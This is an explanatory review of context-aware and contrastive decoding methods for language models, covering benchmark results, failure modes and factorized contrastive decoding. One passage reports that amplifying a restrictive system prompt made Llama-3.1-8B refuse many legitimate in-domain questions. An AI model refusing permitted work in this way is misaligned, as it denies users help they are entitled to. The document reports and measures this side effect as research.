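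Running a whole family of models for every token would be too slow. Instead, the method fine-tunes the amateur on 1.6% of the text of Wikipedia so that the ordinary subtraction comes out close to p∞. Generation then takes no longer than before, but the method now requires training and a model family with several sizes, including very small ones.

They tested it on FactualityPrompts, which gives a model 16,000 sentences from Wikipedia to continue, half of them true and half false. The main error measure is the share of names in the continuation that don't appear in the relevant Wikipedia pages. These are the results with nucleus sampling at 60% from the top 20 tokens:

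| Expert | Method | Names not in the pages | Sentences the pages support | Badly repetitive texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | contrastive decoding | 40.9% | 6.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia 6.9B | asymptotic | 40.0% | 6.6% | 2.7% |
| OPT 6.7B | contrastive decoding | 36.0% | 11.7% | 2.5% |
| OPT 6.7B | asymptotic | 32.3% | 13.4% | 5.2% |

The improvement is less than one point for Pythia and nearly four points for OPT, an older family from Meta. Bad repetition roughly doubled for both, which may explain some of the improvement, because repetitive text has fewer places where a wrong name could be introduced.

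Results on QASC, a science quiz, give better evidence that the new method improves on contrastive decoding by fixing obvious blindness. With only the question in the prompt, the new method was no better than contrastive decoding, giving the right answer a perplexity of 7.77 against 7.74. Adding the relevant facts to the prompt makes the question much easier, and the new method was then clearly better, at 5.02 against 5.69. The small model is most likely to know the answer to an easy question, so the theory predicts that subtracting its predictions does the most damage there.

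Chang and colleagues suggest that CAD extrapolates in a similar way, towards a model with more context. Their remedy is hard to apply to CAD because the passage is either in the prompt or not, so there is no obvious equivalent of a mid-sized model to show where the trend stops being linear.

### Answers that run on or stop short

A model ends its answer by generating a stop token, which has a logit like any other token. The log-odds of continuing versus stopping therefore follow the same linear rule as those of any other pair of tokens, and the contrast can push them beyond their values in both passes.

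Suppose a model has just written the right answer, "Sudan". Without the passage, the log-odds of continuing are −1, a 27% chance. With the passage they are −0.2, or 45%, perhaps because the passage has a sentence that continues after that word. Stopping is more likely in both passes. At α = 1, the contrast adds the 0.8 difference again, which raises the log-odds to 0.6 and the chance of continuing to 65%, so greedy decoding continues past the answer. If the passage instead lowers the odds of continuing, the decoder may stop in the middle of a name that both passes would have finished.

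Jiang and colleagues saw both failures and a third. They gave each model 400 questions that it could answer from memory, along with passages that stated the same correct answer, and raised the exponent τ from 0.75 to 2 (α = 1). They scored the output by exact match, which accepts only the reference answer and its listed variants.

Llama3-8B gave overlong answers, and its exact match fell from 82% to 21%. Asked which country has the most pyramids, it answered "Sudan" at τ = 0.75, but at τ = 2 it copied a whole sentence about Sudan's pyramids from the passage. Qwen2.5-7B cut its answers short, giving "Alexander" for Alexander Fleming and "Greenland" for the Greenland shark, and its exact match fell from 87% to 36%. Mistral-7B fell from 81% to 25%. Its outputs included rows of underscores, a copyright notice from a homework site, and the word "Instructions:" on its own.

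Subtraction doesn't cause all of this damage. A τ of 0.75 interpolates between the two passes, and Llama3-8B had already dropped from 82% to 65% at τ = 1, which is ordinary decoding. It scored 91% without any passage. The passage itself seems to have made this model's answers longer, and subtraction then lengthened them further.

The table gives exact match at each α, followed by F1, which gives partial credit for words shared with the reference answer.

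| Model | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 65 / 74 | 42 / 55 | 31 / 46 | 25 / 40 | 21 / 38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86 / 91 | 74 / 83 | 60 / 74 | 49 / 68 | 36 / 56 |
| Mistral-7B | 83 / 88 | 84 / 88 | 73 / 76 | 47 / 49 | 25 / 28 |
| Llama2-13B | 94 / 96 | 92 / 95 | 86 / 89 | 78 / 84 | 73 / 80 |

The gap between F1 and exact match helps to separate wrong answers from right answers in the wrong form. At α = 1 the gap is 17 points for Llama3-8B and 20 for Qwen2.5-7B, which means many answers that failed exact match still contained some of the right words. It is only 3 points for Mistral-7B, because a row of underscores shares no words with the right answer. F1 is a rough guide, though, because it gives "Alexander" two-thirds of the credit when the right answer is "Alexander Fleming", but gives the long, correct sentence about Sudan only about a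 tenth.

Subtraction penalises whatever the prior favours. Jiang and colleagues have this backwards when they say that Qwen2.5-7B stops early because its prior puts a lot of probability on the stop token and subtraction amplifies it. By their own theorem, subtraction shortens answers if the stop token is more likely with the passage than without it. Consistent with this, Qwen2.5-7B got 74% without a passage, 86% with one and 36% with subtraction at α = 1, as one would expect if its answers were sometimes too long without the passage, about right with it and too short after subtraction.

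Changes in the form of answers can also make the method look better than it is. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the version trained to follow instructions, answers in full sentences, so it almost always fails exact match. On questions where its memory was wrong and the passage was right, CAD raised its exact match from 1.25% to 6.5%, but F1 stayed at 28%. Lee and colleagues found that every contrastive method they tried shortened the full sentences that Mistral-7B often writes, and shorter answers score better on F1. They therefore also compared the methods by exact match and without Mistral-7B.

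Reading a sample of the answers is a better check than either score. O'Brien and Lewis read 100 answers marked wrong from each decoding method on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA. They judged 46 of the contrastive decoding answers and 49 of the ordinary decoding answers to be right, so the scoring was far too strict, but about equally so for both methods.

The filter should remove some of Mistral-7B's filler, if those tokens are as unlikely with the passage as they are without it. It can't do much about answer length. If the full-context pass gives stopping a probability above 91%, the filter removes every alternative and the answer ends. In the Sudan example the split is 45 to 55, so a token that continues the answer can easily pass the filter. The contrast doesn't always change length. On school mathematics problems, O'Brien and Lewis's solutions averaged 217 characters with the contrast and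 215 without. Their amateur and expert models had the same worked examples in their prompts, which probably kept the odds of stopping similar in the two passes.

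## Evidence on faithfulness to a supplied passage

In 2023, Shi and colleagues tested CAD on two sizes each of OPT, LLaMA, GPT-Neo and FLAN-T5. The first three are base models, trained only to continue text. FLAN-T5 is instruction-tuned, meaning Google trained it further on a large set of tasks phrased as instructions. Each model summarised news articles and responded to prompts that contradicted what it had probably memorised.

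### What the tests measure

The news articles came from two collections, CNN-DM and XSUM, which pair each article with a reference summary. ROUGE-L compares the model's summary with the reference by finding the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. A wrong date may barely lower this score. FactKB, a language model that classifies whether a summary agrees with the article, is better suited to catching such errors. Shi and colleagues chose it because its results correlate well with human judgments on these two collections.

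NQ-Swap tests whether a model follows a passage that contradicts what it learned in training. Longpre and colleagues built it in 2021 from Natural Questions (NQ), a set of real search queries with Wikipedia passages that answer them. For questions whose answer is a named entity, such as a person or a place, they replaced that answer in the passage with a random entity of the same type. The replacement counts as the right answer.

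MemoTrap uses proverbs instead of passages. One prompt contains an instruction to write a quote that ends in "early", followed by the opening "Better late than". The model should write "early", although it has memorised the ending "never". CAD's reference pass removes the instruction and leaves only the start of the proverb.

Shi and colleagues scored NQ, NQ-Swap and MemoTrap by exact match, which usually ignores capitals, punctuation and articles but gives no partial credit.

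### The 2023 results

These are the scores with ordinary decoding and then with CAD, using α = 0.5 for summaries and α = 1 for the other tests:

| Model | CNN-DM, ROUGE-L | CNN-DM, FactKB | XSUM, FactKB | MemoTrap | NQ | NQ-Swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 13B | 22.0 → 27.4 | 77.8 → 84.1 | 47.2 → 64.9 | 32.5 → 44.5 | 29.2 → 32.2 | 18.8 → 36.9 |
| OPT 30B | 22.2 → 28.4 | 81.7 → 87.0 | 38.2 → 45.6 | 28.4 → 41.0 | 29.4 → 35.5 | 14.7 → 29.0 |
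| GPT-Neo 3B | 24.3 → 27.7 | 80.5 → 87.5 | 54.0 → 65.1 | 22.5 → 47.3 | 31.9 → 39.9 | 19.1 → 41.2 |
| GPT-Neo 20B | 18.7 → 24.5 | 68.3 → 77.5 | 42.2 → 63.3 | 37.1 → 57.3 | 22.8 → 32.1 | 16.1 → 36.8 |
| LLaMA 13B | 27.1 → 32.6 | 80.2 → 90.8 | 53.5 → 73.4 | 23.8 → 57.1 | 22.3 → 33.6 | 11.7 → 36.7 |
| LLaMA 30B | 25.8 → 31.8 | 76.8 → 87.8 | 47.7 → 66.4 | 25.8 → 50.6 | 23.8 → 34.0 | 9.6 → 37.7 |
| FLAN-T5 3B | 25.5 → 26.1 | 90.2 → 93.9 | 31.9 → 35.9 | 69.2 → 72.2 | 81.8 → 80.3 | 71.4 → 73.3 |
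| FLAN-T5 11B | 25.4 → 27.1 | 90.4 → 93.1 | 29.8 → 35.0 | 82.0 → 88.7 | 85.5 → 82.5 | 73.0 → 77.1 |

CAD improved the summaries of all eight models. One article was an obituary of an Irish actor called Lally. Ordinary decoding produced a summary describing him as a "Westminister actor" who died "aged 82", but neither detail was in the article. CAD's summary named two series he had appeared in, Glenroe and Ballykissangel, and both were in the article.

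Some of the improvement may come from the choice of baseline. Shi and colleagues sampled the summaries at random, and at α = 0.5 the contrast often concentrates the probabilities, which alone would remove some stray words. *AdaCAD* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) used greedy decoding for every method because it did better than sampling on CNN-DM. In its results, CAD scored only about 2 points higher than greedy decoding on AlignScore, another automatic measure of agreement with the source.

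The gains were largest when the prompt contradicted the model's memory. On NQ-Swap, LLaMA-30B gave the substituted answer 9.6% of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with CAD. The CAD figure is slightly above the model's 34.0% on unaltered NQ passages, so the contradiction no longer seemed to reduce its accuracy.

Even so, the model failed on about 60% of the questions. With ordinary decoding, it had scored only 23.8% on NQ, where the passage contains the unaltered answer. Ignoring the passage can't easily explain such a low score, and many of the failures were probably correct answers in the wrong form. CAD's 10-point gain on NQ may therefore come partly from putting answers in the right form, as may some of its 28-point gain on NQ-Swap.

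FLAN-T5 had much less room to improve. The 11B model already scored 73.0% on NQ-Swap. CAD raised this to 77.1% but lowered the model's score on unaltered NQ passages from 85.5% to 82.5%. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to FLAN-T5's training on NQ, which also makes its high NQ scores hard to interpret. But FLAN-T5 also scored 82.0% on MemoTrap, compared with 37.1% for the best base model. Instruction tuning probably teaches a model to follow its prompt, which leaves CAD less to correct. Newer models fit this pattern. Across six instruction-tuned models tested by Lee and colleagues in 2026, CAD raised average F1 on NQ-Swap from 56.9 to 62.4 but lowered it from 76.0 to 72.5 on the same questions with their original passages.

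Shi and colleagues also tested CAD on OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters. They report that as the models grew, CAD's gain on CNN-DM stayed about the same, while its gains on NQ-Swap and MemoTrap increased. They suggest that larger models rely more on memory. The NQ-Swap scores without CAD support this, since the larger model did worse than the smaller one in all three base families. CAD's gain grew less regularly, however, falling on NQ-Swap from 18 points for OPT 13B to 14 for OPT 30B.

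Contrastive decoding with α = 0.5 beat ordinary decoding on all three datasets tested, and higher values helped further on the conflict tests. Those further gains are expected because the prior is nearly always wrong in such tests, which therefore can't show how many right answers a large α would turn wrong.

### Tests by other researchers

Xu (2023) repeated the news experiments in a large reproducibility study and tested CAD on writing summaries that answer a particular query. CAD reduced factual errors and mostly preserved ROUGE scores, which measure overlap with reference summaries.

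CAD did much worse when other researchers tried it on ordinary questions. Wang and colleagues ran it at α = 1 with greedy decoding on six sets of questions. In HotpotQA the model has to combine facts from different paragraphs, and in TabMWP it has to reason over a table. The exact-match scores are again for ordinary decoding and then CAD:

| Model | NQ-Swap | NQ | TriviaQA | PopQA | HotpotQA | TabMWP |
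|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B | 54.9 → 80.4 | 44.3 → 37.9 | 85.5 → 71.4 | 76.7 → 76.8 | 38.3 → 31.9 | 38.3 → 19.3 |
| Llama3-8B | 47.8 → 77.9 | 44.6 → 36.0 | 85.7 → 40.2 | 80.5 → 74.3 | 51.4 → 39.5 | 52.2 → 26.6 |
| Llama3-70B | 55.7 → 81.3 | 44.1 → 34.1 | 90.2 → 54.6 | 86.1 → 75.2 | 56.1 → 40.9 | 66.7 → 48.6 |

CAD raised scores by 25 to 30 points on NQ-Swap but lowered them almost everywhere else. Part of Llama3-8B's 45-point fall on TriviaQA may come from correct answers that lost points for being too long, since the model's answers became overlong in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues. Wang and colleagues also ran a control called NQ-Synth, in which the passage contains the model's own answer, so the two don't conflict. They found that CAD and similar methods hurt performance when there is no conflict.

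The NQ results contradict those of Shi and colleagues, who found that CAD helped every base model on that dataset. The most likely explanation is that the models started from different levels of accuracy. With ordinary decoding, the 2023 base models answered only 22% to 32% of the questions correctly, so almost any increase in reliance on the passage could help. The newer models started at about 44% and had less to gain.

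Both teams used passages that came with the questions, except for PopQA in the later tests. A real system has to search for its passages and sometimes finds the wrong one. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Contrastive Decoding in Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Handling Noisy Contexts*, gave four base models the top Wikipedia result for each question in three question sets, then separated the useful results from the "noisy" ones that didn't supply the answer. CAD did worse than ordinary decoding in all 24 combinations of model, question set and passage type.

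On NQ, for example, CAD lowered Llama3-8B's score from 63.1% to 58.4% with useful passages and from 14.4% to 10.6% with noisy ones. On TriviaQA as a whole, the model scored 61.7% with no passage and 61.3% with a passage and ordinary decoding. With a passage and CAD, it scored 49.7%, 12 points lower than with no passage.

(Both teams were proposing replacements for CAD, so they had a reason to look for tests it would fail. But questions with ordinary or irrelevant passages are hardly an exotic choice.)

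CAD can make a correct answer wrong even when the passage isn't misleading. In an example from *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026), a model correctly named Michael Gambon as the second actor to play Dumbledore, but CAD changed the answer to Richard Harris even though the passage named Gambon.

Kim and colleagues left out instruction-tuned models because such a model might begin with "According to the given context" when it has a passage but start with the answer when it doesn't. The predictions with and without the passage would then differ at the first word for reasons unrelated to the evidence, and CAD would amplify that difference, as it did with "not provided" in the earlier "1960" example.

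### Relevant, conflicting and irrelevant passages

The broadest comparison is *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which benchmarks seven techniques for changing how much a model uses its context, on up to 11 models. It omits CAD but includes two related methods that also compare predictions made with and without the context. COIECD looks for signs of a conflict and adjusts the contrast to match. Adaptive contrastive decoding (ACD), which Kim and colleagues proposed, takes a weighted average of the two sets of logits, so it never goes beyond the full-context prediction.

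CUB uses three datasets. CounterFact has one-sentence facts, some altered. NQ has Wikipedia passages, including some with a swapped answer, and DRUID has real claims and evidence from the web for fact-checking. With a relevant or conflicting passage, a model scores a point for giving the answer the passage supports. With an irrelevant passage, it scores a point for keeping the answer it gave without a passage, whether or not that answer is correct.

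The two relatives fail in opposite directions on the base version of Qwen2.5-32B, a model from Alibaba:

| Decoding | CounterFact, conflicting | CounterFact, irrelevant | NQ, relevant | NQ, conflicting | NQ, irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 77.6 | 77.2 | 77.3 | 66.7 | 39.7 |
| COIECD | 96.5 | 58.5 | 76.1 | 67.4 | 32.7 |
| ACD | 2.3 | 92.6 | 75.7 | 56.1 | 57.6 |

COIECD made the model follow nearly all of CounterFact's altered facts, but it barely helped with conflicting NQ passages and made the model more easily distracted by irrelevant ones. ACD kept irrelevant passages from distracting the model, but it also almost entirely stopped the model from accepting CounterFact's altered facts. None of the seven techniques handled both relevant and irrelevant passages well, and on NQ and DRUID, each technique's average gain across all passage types was close to zero.

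Hagström and colleagues warn that artificial conflicts make techniques look better than they are. Their main evidence is that three techniques reached nearly 100% on CounterFact's conflicts without comparable gains on NQ or DRUID: better prompts, fine-tuning and a method that suppresses the parts of a network that recall memorised facts. COIECD shows the same gap on Qwen2.5-32B, gaining 19 points on CounterFact's conflicts, 8 on DRUID's and less than 1 on NQ's. But its effect was erratic, and it lowered the instruction-tuned 7B version's CounterFact score from 25.9 to 9.1.

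They attribute part of the inflation to CounterFact's default prompt, which had no instruction to rely on the supplied fact. Choosing a better prompt from a set of 12 raised the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-32B's score on the conflicts from 4.9 to 95.3. The same doubt applies to CAD's original results, because the example NQ-Swap prompt that Shi and colleagues show is a document followed by a question, with no instruction to answer from the document. An instruction might have achieved some of what CAD did, at least in models trained to follow instructions.

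### Obedience and truth

NQ-Swap counts an answer as correct only if it matches the false answer planted in the passage, so a model that always gave the true answer would score close to zero. CUB altered a passage in the same way, changing the filming location of the television series *The Crossing* from British Columbia, where it was filmed, to New York City. Only "New York City" counts as correct. LLaMA-30B's rise from 9.6% to 37.7% on NQ-Swap therefore means that CAD made it give the planted answer about four times as often.

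Hagström and colleagues scored the same outputs for agreement with the passage and with the true answer. On CounterFact's conflicting passages, COIECD raised Qwen2.5-32B's agreement with the passage from 77.6% to 96.5% and lowered its agreement with the true answer from 21.4% to 3.2%.

NQ-Swap alters the answers in its passages because a model that answers correctly from an unaltered passage may have either read the answer or remembered it. A model that gives the altered answer probably read it in the passage. NQ-Swap is therefore a reasonable test of whether a model will accept a correction, such as Argentina's third World Cup win, but it can't test whether the model recognises which corrections to accept, because rejecting one never earns credit.

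NQ-Swap may also exaggerate how strongly models favor their memorized answers over a supplied passage. Swapping one name can leave the rest of the passage at odds with the new answer. Huang describes a study that instead used coherent passages supporting the false answer, and found that models were highly receptive to such a passage when it was their only outside source. The researchers attributed part of the difference to the evidence being more persuasive. Models may therefore need less help from CAD to use a well-written document with new information than the NQ-Swap scores suggest.

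## Choosing what to change in the weakened prompt

Contrastive decoding amplifies the effect of whatever differs between the full prompt and the weakened one. CAD removes the passage from the weakened prompt, so it amplifies every effect the passage has on the model's predictions, including making "not provided" a more likely reply. Changing a different part of the prompt would amplify a different effect.

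Huang warns that if two passes differ in more than one way, an experiment can't show which difference produced the result. CAD's passes do differ in two ways, because an instruction to use the passage makes no sense without a passage. These are the prompts that Lee and colleagues used to compare CAD with two alternatives:

| Pass | Instruction | Passage |
|---|---|---|
| full context | "Answer the question using the passage." | the right one |
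| reference, passage removed (CAD) | "Answer the question." | none |
| reference, passage swapped | "Answer the question using the passage." | another question's |
| reference, instruction reversed | "Answer the question using your own knowledge and ignore the passage." | the right one |

### Removing the passage or swapping it

Removing the passage penalises answers that the model already knows. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this penalty in *Accept or Repair*, a companion study that shares an author team and many of its runs with the first. They took correct answers that six models had sampled from ordinary passages, kept those that appeared in the passage, and counted how many became wrong under each contrast. Removing the passage, as CAD does, made 15.1% of them wrong when the model also knew the answer from memory and 11.5% when it didn't. The figures were 9.0% and 9.9% with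 a swapped passage, and 7.1% and 9.1% with a reversed instruction. The extra damage to known answers therefore seems specific to removing the passage.

*Enhancing Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models through Contrastive Decoding* (Zhao, Monti and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of replacing the passage in the weakened prompt with an irrelevant one. Because both prompts contain a passage, the subtraction can cancel out the effect of merely having one.

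The "1960" example shows how this helps. With the right passage, the model gave "1960" a probability of 0.60, "not" 0.30 and everything else 0.10. Suppose that with an irrelevant passage it gives "1960" 0.20, "not" 0.75 and everything else 0.05, because that passage doesn't contain the answer. At α = 1, the CAD formula scores "1960" at 0.60²/0.20, or 1.8, "not" at 0.12 and the rest at 0.2. After normalization, "1960" has a probability of 0.85, compared with only 0.08 when the reference had no passage.

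Later papers mostly test this two-pass version, often under the name random-passage contrastive decoding. The rule that Zhao and colleagues proposed has three passes:

adjusted logit = no-passage logit + α × (full logit − irrelevant-passage logit)

At α = 0, the model answers from memory. At α = 1, the paper's usual fixed setting, the rule takes the ordinary prediction with the passage and subtracts the change that an irrelevant passage makes to the prior. If an irrelevant passage doesn't change the prior, the result is ordinary decoding with the passage. Unlike CAD, the rule at this setting has no term that pushes the answer away from the prior.

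The gains were correspondingly small. With the correct Wikipedia passage in the prompt, the rule raised exact match on NQ by 0.5 to 3.2 points for the largest model in each of five families. Their own implementation of CAD, with α = 0.5, lowered exact match for all five. On passages with a swapped answer, their method gained only 0.7 to 2.4 points. On TriviaQA, the fixed rule raised Llama 2 70B from 76.1% to 78.4%, but that model scored 79.7% with no passage at all, so the rule may only have recovered some answers the model could already give without the passage.

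The choice of irrelevant passage matters too. Llama 2 70B's score on NQ rose from 56.1% to 56.7% with a random passage, 58.0% with a fixed text with no useful content, and 58.9% with the passage least similar to the right one. Zhao and colleagues avoided low-ranked search results because even the hundredth result may contain relevant information. If the supposedly irrelevant passage supports the right answer, the subtraction penalises that answer.

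### Changing the instruction

In *Instructive Decoding*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023) kept the input the same and weakened the instruction. They tried deleting it, replacing it with a random word, and cutting some of its words and shuffling the rest. They also tried replacing it with an order that began "Always respond with the opposite of what you're asked".

Their decoder picks the token with the highest value of

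full logit − ε × reference logit

usually with ε = 0.3. Dividing this by 1 − ε doesn't change which token comes first, and it gives the CAD formula with α = ε/(1 − ε), or about 0.43. Their results were stable for ε between 0.1 and 0.4, which corresponds to α between 0.11 and 0.67.

The experiments used four instruction-tuned models and 119 language tasks that were not in the models' training data. With the "opposite" instruction as the reference, the average ROUGE-L score rose by 1.1 to 1.4 points. Deleting the instruction instead raised it by 0.7 to 1.3 points, so most of the benefit did not depend on using the opposite instruction. The worse a weakened instruction performed on its own, the more it helped as a reference. Alpaca-7B, which had trained on a different collection of instructions, improved much more, from 23.6 to 31.4.

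Performance on some tasks fell sharply even when the average rose. OpenSNI-7B, one of the four models, gained 1.4 points overall but fell from 43.3 to 34.6 on word analogies. Some models also did worse at tagging keywords. Kim and colleagues found that for this task the model's internal representations of the original and weakened instructions partly overlapped, which would leave less to contrast.

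*Steer Model beyond Assistant* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to system prompts, the standing instructions a developer places before the user's messages. The full-context pass uses the developer's system prompt, and the reference pass uses a default such as "You are a helpful assistant". The contrast amplifies whatever distinguishes the requested role from the usual assistant, which can include a general unwillingness to answer.

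In one test, the system prompt restricted a model to a field such as medicine and told it to refuse other questions. With ordinary decoding, Llama-3.1-8B refused only 18% of off-topic questions and accepted 99% of questions in its field. At α = 1 it refused 61% of off-topic questions but accepted only 73% of those in its field, and at α = 2 it refused 81% and accepted 44%. Acceptance fell for all five models in Dong and colleagues' results with the default reference, although they write at one point that it stays stable or rises.

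A more specific reference prompt, describing an overly helpful assistant that answers every question regardless of its role, reduced this side effect. With this prompt at α = 3, Llama-3.1-8B refused 63% of off-topic questions and still accepted 96% of legitimate ones. However, it refused only 5% of disguised off-topic questions, compared with 15% with the default reference prompt at α = 1. *PromptCD* (2026) uses similar pairs of prompts, one encouraging a behaviour and the other discouraging it.

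Large coefficients also reduced general ability. When the system prompt described a weak mathematics student, Qwen2.5-14B solved 91% of the problems with ordinary decoding and 11% at α = 2, as intended. But when it described a strong student, accuracy also fell, from 92.5% to 75.5%. Dong and colleagues recommend starting with α between 0.5 and 1.

### An instruction that appears in both prompts

Text shared by both prompts cancels out only if it shifts the log-odds equally in both passes. In *Lost in Contrast*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a case where shared text does not cancel out, using models that answer questions about images. Their main reference pass had a distorted copy of the image, and they added an instruction that allowed the model to answer "UNKNOWN".

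This instruction usually had a stronger effect with the distorted image, where uncertainty is more appropriate. Suppose it raises the log-odds of "UNKNOWN" over a wrong answer by 2 with the clear image and by 3 with the distorted one. At α = 1, contrastive decoding combines these shifts into 2 × 2 − 3 = 1, half the instruction's effect under ordinary decoding, so the model may give the wrong answer when it should abstain.

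Leaving the instruction out of the reference prompt causes the opposite problem, because nothing is subtracted and the effect doubles to 4. With this version, the model LLaVA-Mistral abstained on about three quarters of 2,424 questions about food photographs, often without good reason.

Zhang and colleagues therefore add a third pass. They compute the contrast between the clear and distorted images without the instruction, then add it to the clear-image prediction made with the instruction. The instruction keeps its normal effect of 2 for any value of α. They tested this method on questions that blind people had asked about their own photographs, using a score that credits both correct answers and justified abstentions. It beat all the existing methods they compared on each of nine models.

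### The passage and the directive, one at a time

Lee and colleagues tried to separate the two changes that CAD makes together. They divided the prompt into the passage, the question, a sentence about the answer's format, and a directive that tells the model what to do with the passage. They then either replaced the directive with its opposite or swapped the passage for one from another question, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged.

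To measure each effect, the researchers tested 200 questions, once with a counterfactual passage from NQ-Swap and once with the original passage. Six models sampled answers from the full prompt. For each sampled token, the researchers recorded how far its log-probability fell when they replaced one part of the prompt.

On counterfactual passages, replacing the directive lowered a token's log-probability by a median of 0.37, making the token 69% as likely. Replacing the passage lowered it by about 7.2, making the token less than a thousandth as likely. Across both sets of passages, the effect of replacing the passage was a median of 22 times as large as the effect of replacing the directive.

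These averages include tokens that follow almost automatically from the format or the words already written. The gap is smaller for the most important choice, between the passage's answer and the memorised one. Replacing the passage moved the log-odds between those two answers a median of 7.3 times as far as replacing the directive, and only 2.9 times as far in Llama-3.1-8B. The passage alone accounted for a median of 85% of the shift that CAD's reference caused. CAD therefore mostly amplifies the passage's influence, and its single coefficient can't strengthen the directive separately.

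The two effects are worth strengthening separately because they change differently when the passage is ordinary. The median directive effect fell by 59%, from 0.37 to 0.15, while the passage effect fell by 31%. This makes sense because the reversed directive tells the model to answer from memory, so the two directives lead to different answers when the passage contradicts that memory and to the same answer when it agrees. A contrast between directives should therefore act mainly where there is a conflict, whereas a contrast between passages acts nearly everywhere.

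### Two references with two coefficients

The resulting method, factorized contrastive decoding, has one reference pass for each replacement:

adjusted logit = full logit + α_D × (full logit − reversed-directive logit) + α_P × (full logit − swapped-passage logit)

Lee and colleagues set α_D to 1.0 and α_P to 0.5, so the full logit has a total weight of 2.5. If α_D is zero, the rule reduces to the two-pass version of random-passage contrast, and if α_P is zero, it reduces to Instructive Decoding with a reversed directive. The passage has a stronger influence than the directive despite its smaller coefficient. It moves the choice between the two answers about seven times as far, so with half the coefficient its contribution is still more than three times as large.

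They tested the method on six instruction-tuned models: four Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Two of the five benchmarks, NQ-Swap and FaithEval, had counterfactual passages. FaithEval has multiple-choice questions, and its passages support a false option. The other three benchmarks had ordinary passages. They were the original versions of the NQ-Swap passages, SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia paragraphs) and HotpotQA.

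Each benchmark supplied 200 examples for choosing the coefficients and up to 800 others for the test, and the results are averages over three random seeds. Each method had to use the same coefficients for every model and benchmark. All methods used the same random numbers, so their answers differed only where their token scores differed.

The table shows each method's change in score from ordinary sampling, in points, using accuracy for FaithEval and F1 for the rest. The fifth column shows the share of ordinary sampling's correct answers that became wrong under each method.

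| What the reference changes | α | Counterfactual | Ordinary | Right ordinary answers made wrong | Ordinary, with α doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| passage removed (CAD) | 1 | +7.8 | −2.1 | 7.1% | −7.7 |
| passage swapped | 1 | +5.8 | −0.3 | 5.0% | −4.2 |
| directive reversed | 2 | +5.8 | 0.0 | 5.3% | −4.3 |
| both, in separate passes | 1.0 and 0.5 | +7.2 | +0.8 | 3.7% | −1.2 |

The two-reference method kept most of CAD's gain on counterfactual passages and turned about half as many right answers wrong on ordinary ones. Doubling both of its coefficients raised the counterfactual gain to 8.2 points with little downside. CAD scores higher overall only if counterfactual passages get more than 82% of the weight, and few real document collections contradict what a model learned in training that often.

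The 0.8-point average gain on ordinary passages depends on a single model, Mistral-7B, which gained 7.0 points, probably in part because its answers became shorter. Of the other five models, Qwen3-4B gained 1.4 points and four lost between 0.2 and 1.7. Without Mistral-7B, the average change is about −0.4 points for the two-reference method and −2.6 for CAD, so the advantage over CAD remains, but the improvement on ordinary passages doesn't generalise well.

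CAD also looks worse in this table than it had to. On the examples used for choosing coefficients, it did equally well at α = 0.5 and α = 1, and the selection rule kept 1 because the original paper had recommended it. *Accept or Repair* gives the test results for each coefficient, with the change on counterfactual passages first and the change on ordinary ones second:

| α | Passage removed | Passage swapped | Directive reversed |
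|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | +3.7 / +0.2 | +2.8 / +0.8 | +1.5 / +0.4 |
| 0.5 | +5.9 / −0.1 | +4.5 / +0.7 | +2.7 / +0.5 |
| 1 | +7.8 / −2.1 | +5.8 / −0.3 | +4.5 / +0.8 |
| 2 | +8.0 / −7.7 | +5.7 / −4.2 | +5.8 / 0.0 |
| 4 | not tested | not tested | +4.2 / −4.3 |

CAD with a coefficient of 0.5 performs about as well as a swapped passage with a coefficient of 1 or a reversed directive with a coefficient of 2. With a single reference, then, choosing a suitable coefficient matters at least as much as choosing what to change. None of these settings matches the two-reference method on both kinds of passage.

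### Which parts of the method matter

Lee and colleagues also tested variants that change one feature of the method. These are average scores over the six models:

| Variant | Counterfactual | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary sampling | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| lower temperature, no contrast | 60.5 | 74.9 |
| full method | 67.4 | 75.5 |
| reversed directive only, α = 1.0 | 64.7 | 75.5 |
| swapped passage only, α = 0.5 | 64.8 | 75.4 |
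| two different swapped passages | 66.2 | 74.6 |
| both changes in one reference prompt | 67.3 | 74.1 |
| both references, α = 1 for each | 67.8 | 74.4 |
| directive deleted instead of reversed, plus swapped passage | 65.8 | 75.9 |

Lowering the temperature barely helped, so the gain doesn't come from making the output more concentrated. Averaging the contrast over two swapped passages takes as many forward passes as the full method but gained less on both kinds of passage, so the directive adds something that a second passage doesn't. Combining both changes in one reference prompt, or giving both references the same coefficient, did as well on counterfactual passages but lost more than a point on ordinary ones. Rewording the reversed directive changed the overall score by only 0.1 points.

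A stricter prompt produced part of the improvement without contrastive decoding. Telling the models to follow the passage even if it contradicted their prior knowledge raised the NQ-Swap score from 56.9 to 60.3. The two-reference method scored 64.9 with the standard prompt and 66.8 with the stricter one.

The method also helped with passages that don't contain the answer. When told to reply "unknown" in such cases, the models did so 44.1% of the time with ordinary sampling and 50.0% with the two-reference method, and all six improved. The test had no answerable questions, so it can't show whether the models also replied "unknown" more often when the passage did contain the answer.

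### MemoTrap and other models

Changing only one part of the prompt also worked on MemoTrap's altered proverbs. Ordinary sampling produced the requested last word 66.0% of the time. Removing the whole instruction from the reference prompt, as CAD does, raised this to 69.1%. Lee and colleagues instead kept the instruction to write a quote with a particular ending, but replaced the requested word with one from another example, which gave 72.0%. Replacing it with the memorised ending gave 72.7%, a difference small enough to be chance, so they did not need to know what the model had memorised.

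Factorized contrastive decoding needs access to the model's next-token probabilities and a prompt whose directive and passage are separate. Lee and colleagues tested it only in English, on short or multiple-choice answers. They say it still needs testing on irrelevant passages and long answers. The lack of tests on irrelevant passages is an important gap because CAD lost accuracy on them.

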